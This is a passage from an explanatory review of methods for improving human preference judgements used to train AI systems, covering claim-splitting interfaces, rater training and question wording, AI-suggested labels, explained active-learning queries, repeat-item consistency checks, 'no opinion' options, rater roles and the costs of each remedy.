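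These distortions may affect the final model less than they affect the labels. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges assess 15,406 responses in five formats, then used the verdicts to choose training examples for 66 models. The format made a large difference to the judgements. With yes-or-no verdicts, responses tied for the top score on over three-quarters of prompts, and a scale from 0 to 100 worked like one with only 7 to 12 levels. In comparisons, each judge favoured responses in a particular position on the page, but which position varied between judges. The chosen examples produced better models than random ones did, but Gondara and colleagues detected no difference between the models produced by different formats. They may have missed small differences, and a slight bias can grow more when a chatbot is optimised against a judge's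 scores than when the judge only chooses examples to imitate.

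## Can better interfaces, instructions and training fix the problem?

Statistical corrections apply to answers that raters have already given, and those answers alone aren't enough to distinguish a bias from a value. The alternative is to collect better answers by making responses easier to compare, teaching raters how to judge them or changing the question.

### Splitting long responses into claims

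Much of a rater's work is finding where two long texts differ. The interface in *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does part of this work. GPT-4 splits each response into claims with one piece of information each, keeping the original words where possible. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two responses. On the sunset pair, a line labelled "scattering" might connect A's correct claim to B's error, which a rater could easily miss in six paragraphs. Raters can still read the full texts and can collapse the claims.

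In the main test, 160 people recruited online each compared five pairs of chatbot responses in an ordinary interface and five in DxHF. They picked the response with the better existing label 61.6% of the time in the ordinary interface and 66.3% in DxHF (p = 0.03). DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

If the labels are right and the errors are random, one DxHF judgement contains about as much information as two ordinary ones, because the lead over guessing rises from 11.6 points to 16.3. DxHF would then save time overall, despite taking 18 seconds longer, whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds.

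But Shi and colleagues measure "accuracy" as agreement with the earlier raters whose choices make up Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with those raters. Higher agreement could mean that people read more carefully, or that the interface drew their attention to the same features that had attracted the earlier raters.

The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who had reported complete certainty. This fits their simulations, in which splitting responses into claims helped most when the simulated rater chose more randomly. However, participants reported their certainty after using each interface, and several said DxHF made them more confident, so the unsure answers from the two interfaces may not be comparable.

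A smaller study tested which features mattered. Its 36 participants made 108 comparisons with each version, and the reported percentages imply 72 matches with the full interface, 71 without the connecting lines and 68 without the grey shading. Participants rated the full version the most useful, but the differences in matches are too small to show that either feature improved their choices.

The main study also used only ten pairs. Shi and colleagues had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. They had also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so they didn't test whether DxHF stops raters from choosing the longer response. They consider DxHF unsuited to judging coherence, tone or style. In the reassuring cancer answer, the sentence saying that fear is normal might appear in pale grey because it doesn't directly answer the question. The lines could also encourage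 raters to give extra weight to whatever both responses mention, a habit that people find hard to drop even without the lines.

### Judging a drive by its score or its decisions

A clearer interface doesn't help if raters answer a different question from the one the training algorithm is designed for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this problem with a simple driving game. A car loses a point for each move but gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. Raters watch two short clips of the car and choose one.

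Suppose both clips last three moves and start five moves from the goal. In the first, the car picks up two coins while driving away from the goal. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal and finds no coins. (Coins disappear once collected in this example.)

| | Score during the clip | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, away from the goal | −1 | 41 | 4 |
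| No coins, towards the goal | −3 | 45 | 0 |

The partial-return model assumes that people compare the scores earned during the clips. The gap is 2, so by the same logistic formula as in the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of raters should choose the clip with the coins. The regret model assumes that people compare how much each clip gave up relative to the best possible play:

regret = best score from the start − (score so far + best score from here)

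By this model, 98% should choose the drive towards the goal. If raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, their choices can look like a dislike of coins.

The two models usually coincide when raters judge a single chatbot response, because nothing follows it. They could differ in longer conversations. A tutor that gives away the answer may please a student now but teach them less by the end of the conversation, so raters need to know whether to judge a response by its immediate effect or its likely result.

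### Showing, training and rewording

Researchers usually choose a model that fits how people already judge, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgements fit a chosen model. They taught every participant the points system, then tried three interventions.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each clip | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
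| Train raters, then test in the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Train raters, then test in a new game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The first intervention showed raters each clip's score or its regret, without telling them to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward and wouldn't need raters.

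In the second experiment, raters learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised on example pairs with feedback. The question also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons. For instance, raters were asked which path had the highest "score so far", which they would answer by doing a sum rather than by expressing a preference.

The third intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a wording meant to make raters consider where the car ended up, including the effect of luck. Instead, it significantly shifted choices towards regret, which ignores luck. A developer would therefore need to test a new wording before relying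 on it.

Most interventions also helped the algorithm learn a reward that produced near-optimal driving. The exception was training raters to choose by partial return in the original game, which made the learned reward worse even though raters had followed the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return model, which sometimes can't determine the reward from raters' choices.

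Training raters to use regret did not carry over to a second game with a spaceship and a different points system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a harder calculation and then a new game tired people out. On seven-point scales, raters who had learned regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and thought they were worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The untrained group's choices also fitted the regret model fairly well already, which left less to gain. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

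Exclusions make the small samples harder to interpret. The researchers replaced participants who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the original training experiment, they replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. In the rewording experiment, they replaced 33 of 60. Commercial raters who failed such a check might still supply labels.

### Are raters being made to fit the algorithm?

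One objection to these methods is that they make people fit a formula, when the formula should describe people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how raters turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. In the driving game, asking about immediate outcomes changes which facts count towards the choice, but a coin is still worth one point.

The researchers could check this because they had set the points, but nobody has a points table for the cancer answers. If a developer changes "Which response is better?" to "Which response would help the patient decide on treatment?", more raters will probably choose the candid answer. The developer couldn't tell from those choices whether raters were expressing the same values more precisely or the new question had made them value comfort less.

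Developers could partly check whether a rule expresses what raters think by asking how often they agree with it. Raters trained on regret in the original game averaged 6.3 on a scale where 7 meant they always agreed with the rule. Those trained on partial return averaged 4.2, yet they followed the rule closely, so compliance is poor evidence that raters agree with a rule.

The original question, "Which do you prefer?", isn't neutral either, because it leaves raters to decide whether to judge what happens in the moment or the result, and they may decide differently. Some steering is unavoidable, so it matters that outsiders can see it. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public documents on alignment from 2017 onwards and found that the company discloses too little about its use of human feedback for outsiders to evaluate whose values its systems reflect.

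Interfaces that use AI can steer raters more directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or ignore them. Majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, whether or not the interface disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI.

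The suggestions changed the findings as well as the agreement rate. Without them, raters applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest reason for a decision about vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19. Raters felt more confident but were no faster, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, unanimous agreement among five raters rose from 8% to 38%, which a developer judging the interface by agreement would have considered a success.

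DxHF steers raters less than this, because it doesn't recommend a winner. But a language model still writes the claims, and another model determines which ones fade to grey. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias, and one of their participants warned that analysing claims separately can mislead a rater who never reads the whole text.

### Telling raters what the system needs to know

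A developer can also use active learning, in which the system picks the pair of responses whose comparison should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. Raters normally don't learn why they were given that pair.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) added an explanation before a robot's questions. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee while keeping it upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from a person. The robot had already received demonstrations that neglected one of these four aims. The explanation identified that aim and included a request to focus on it.

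Merker and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry model includes what the rater pays attention to:

log-odds of choosing A = sum of (attention × weight × difference between A and B)

The sum includes every feature, such as distance from the laptop. Without an explanation, the system sets attention to the same level for all features. When there is an explanation, it sets attention to zero for every feature except the neglected one, so it attributes the whole choice to that feature.

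After ten questions, the robot had learned the intended behaviour significantly better when people saw the explanation. Directing the questions at the neglected feature helped too, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered workload on the NASA-TLX. The results are encouraging for so few people, but the researchers told the system which feature the demonstrations had neglected. In practice the system would have to identify that feature itself, and could direct raters' attention to the wrong one.

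Explanations didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people didn't clearly prefer having them. One participant "liked balancing the [features]" instead of focusing on one. If the system is designed to treat each answer as being about one feature, it will misinterpret answers from raters who keep balancing several.

Focusing raters on one feature is riskier when the developer wants to learn a trade-off. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, explained questions helped at first, but in some settings the results later levelled off or declined because the answers didn't show how to balance the neglected feature against the others. If raters compare the two cancer answers only for warmth, nearly all will choose the reassuring one. The developer will learn that raters can recognise warmth, but not how many figures they would give up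 for it. Methods that use response times or ask which of two pairs is easier don't focus raters on one feature, but they have their own problems with long texts.

### Repeated and reworded items

It is hard to tell whether any of these changes has improved judgements of value, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend building checks into the data instead. A developer can show a rater the same item in a later session, reword it without changing its meaning or swap the order of the responses. The score for each check is simple:

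consistency = matching answers / repeated items

Guessing between two responses would produce a score near 0.5. The developer can count two ratings as matching if they are within a set distance, such as 15 points out of 100. Changes over time suggest that the rater has no settled opinion, changes after rewording suggest that the wording helped to create the preference, and changes after a swap suggest that the rater is using position as a shortcut.

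Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. It would be more informative about a pool of raters than about individuals. If 5% of a rater's 200 items are repeats, the developer gets ten matches or mismatches, and a rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily match on five or on nine. A hundred such raters would supply 1,000 repeats, enough to estimate the pool's average consistency to within a few percentage points and to compare two interfaces.

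Many preference datasets can't support even this, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. Developers have to plan the repeats before collecting the data.

A high score on repeat tests doesn't prove that the answers are valid. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both will pass every time, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. To find the cause, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing whether particular items work differently in different groups. Repeat tests also don't reveal a bias that never varies, such as always picking the longer response.

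### Letting raters say they have no opinion

An option to decline should keep out some answers from people with no real opinion, but survey researchers disagree about whether it does more good than harm. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Respondents were more likely to choose the option if they had less education or put little effort into answering, and they chose it more often later in the survey. Leaving it out didn't make answers less consistent over time or change how they varied with an experimental change in the questions. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may lose real opinions without improving the remaining data.

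Their results are a warning for developers whose raters work through hundreds of items. But people also decline to answer for better reasons than saving effort. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* lists mixed feelings, a neutral view that the scale doesn't allow for, and confusion about the question or the scale. It also notes that later studies conflict on how offering the option to decline affects data quality. With only one button for declining, the developer can't tell these reasons apart. A form could offer separate answers for "equally good", "I can't judge this" and "the question is unclear", and the developer could check whether raters use them more towards the end of a session.

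The driving experiments suggest that raters need to decline less often when instructions are clearer. Of 500 comparisons in each group of the original training experiment, raters answered "can't tell" 27 times without special training, 9 times after training on regret and 3 times after training on partial return. Some of the additional answers from trained raters may reflect the rule they were taught more than their own preferences.

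### Matching the question to the rater's role

The right remedy depends on why the developer wants the judgement. Coyne argues that a rater's role should determine how the developer words the question, checks the answers and combines them.

| Rater's role | Example of a question | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' standards | Which response fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers | Majority |
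| Give evidence about a fact | Is this statement true? | Look for agreement between qualified raters | Majority |
| Give evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Check that raters represent the public | Percentage |
| Decide on the public's behalf | Should the system be able to write this? | Check that raters represent the public | By a rule that the public could accept as fair |

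A quality check on raters can defeat the purpose of consulting them if it screens out disagreement. Suppose a developer recruits a representative panel to decide how candid a chatbot should be with patients, then removes anyone who disagrees with the developer's own sample answers. The remaining members will mostly repeat the developer's opinion, which will then appear to have public support.

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and handling each separately. Oncologists could check the survival rate in the candid cancer answer, perhaps with an interface like DxHF, while a panel of the public reads both answers whole and weighs candour against comfort. Coyne's argument is philosophical, and nobody seems to have tested this approach against a single overall rating. It would also require more raters, and someone would still have to decide how to combine the parts.

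### What the remedies cost

The burden on a rater looks different over a long contract than in a short experiment. The table estimates it for one rater who makes 2,000 judgements, assuming each repeated item takes four minutes.

| Remedy | Extra time | Material used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| DxHF | 10 hours | Ten pairs of chatbot answers, judged for helpfulness |
| Training on a preference model | About 15 minutes, once | Driving and spaceship games |
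| Rewording the question | None | Driving games |
| Explained questions | Not reported | A simulated robot carrying coffee |
| Repeating 5% of items | Nearly 7 hours | Chatbot conversations and harm ratings |

The training figure comes from participants' pay, which implies that sessions lasted about 30 minutes with the lessons and 15 without. Teaching people to judge chatbot answers might take much longer than teaching them to add up coins, but the developer would pay for it only once per rater.

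Only the consistency checks have been tested directly on value-laden AI content, and they detect unstable answers but don't fix them. The "no opinion" experiments studied people's attitudes, but in household surveys. The closest thing to a tested fix for a moral question is the confirmation pop-up in the kidney experiments, which did little to make answers to the hard cases more stable.
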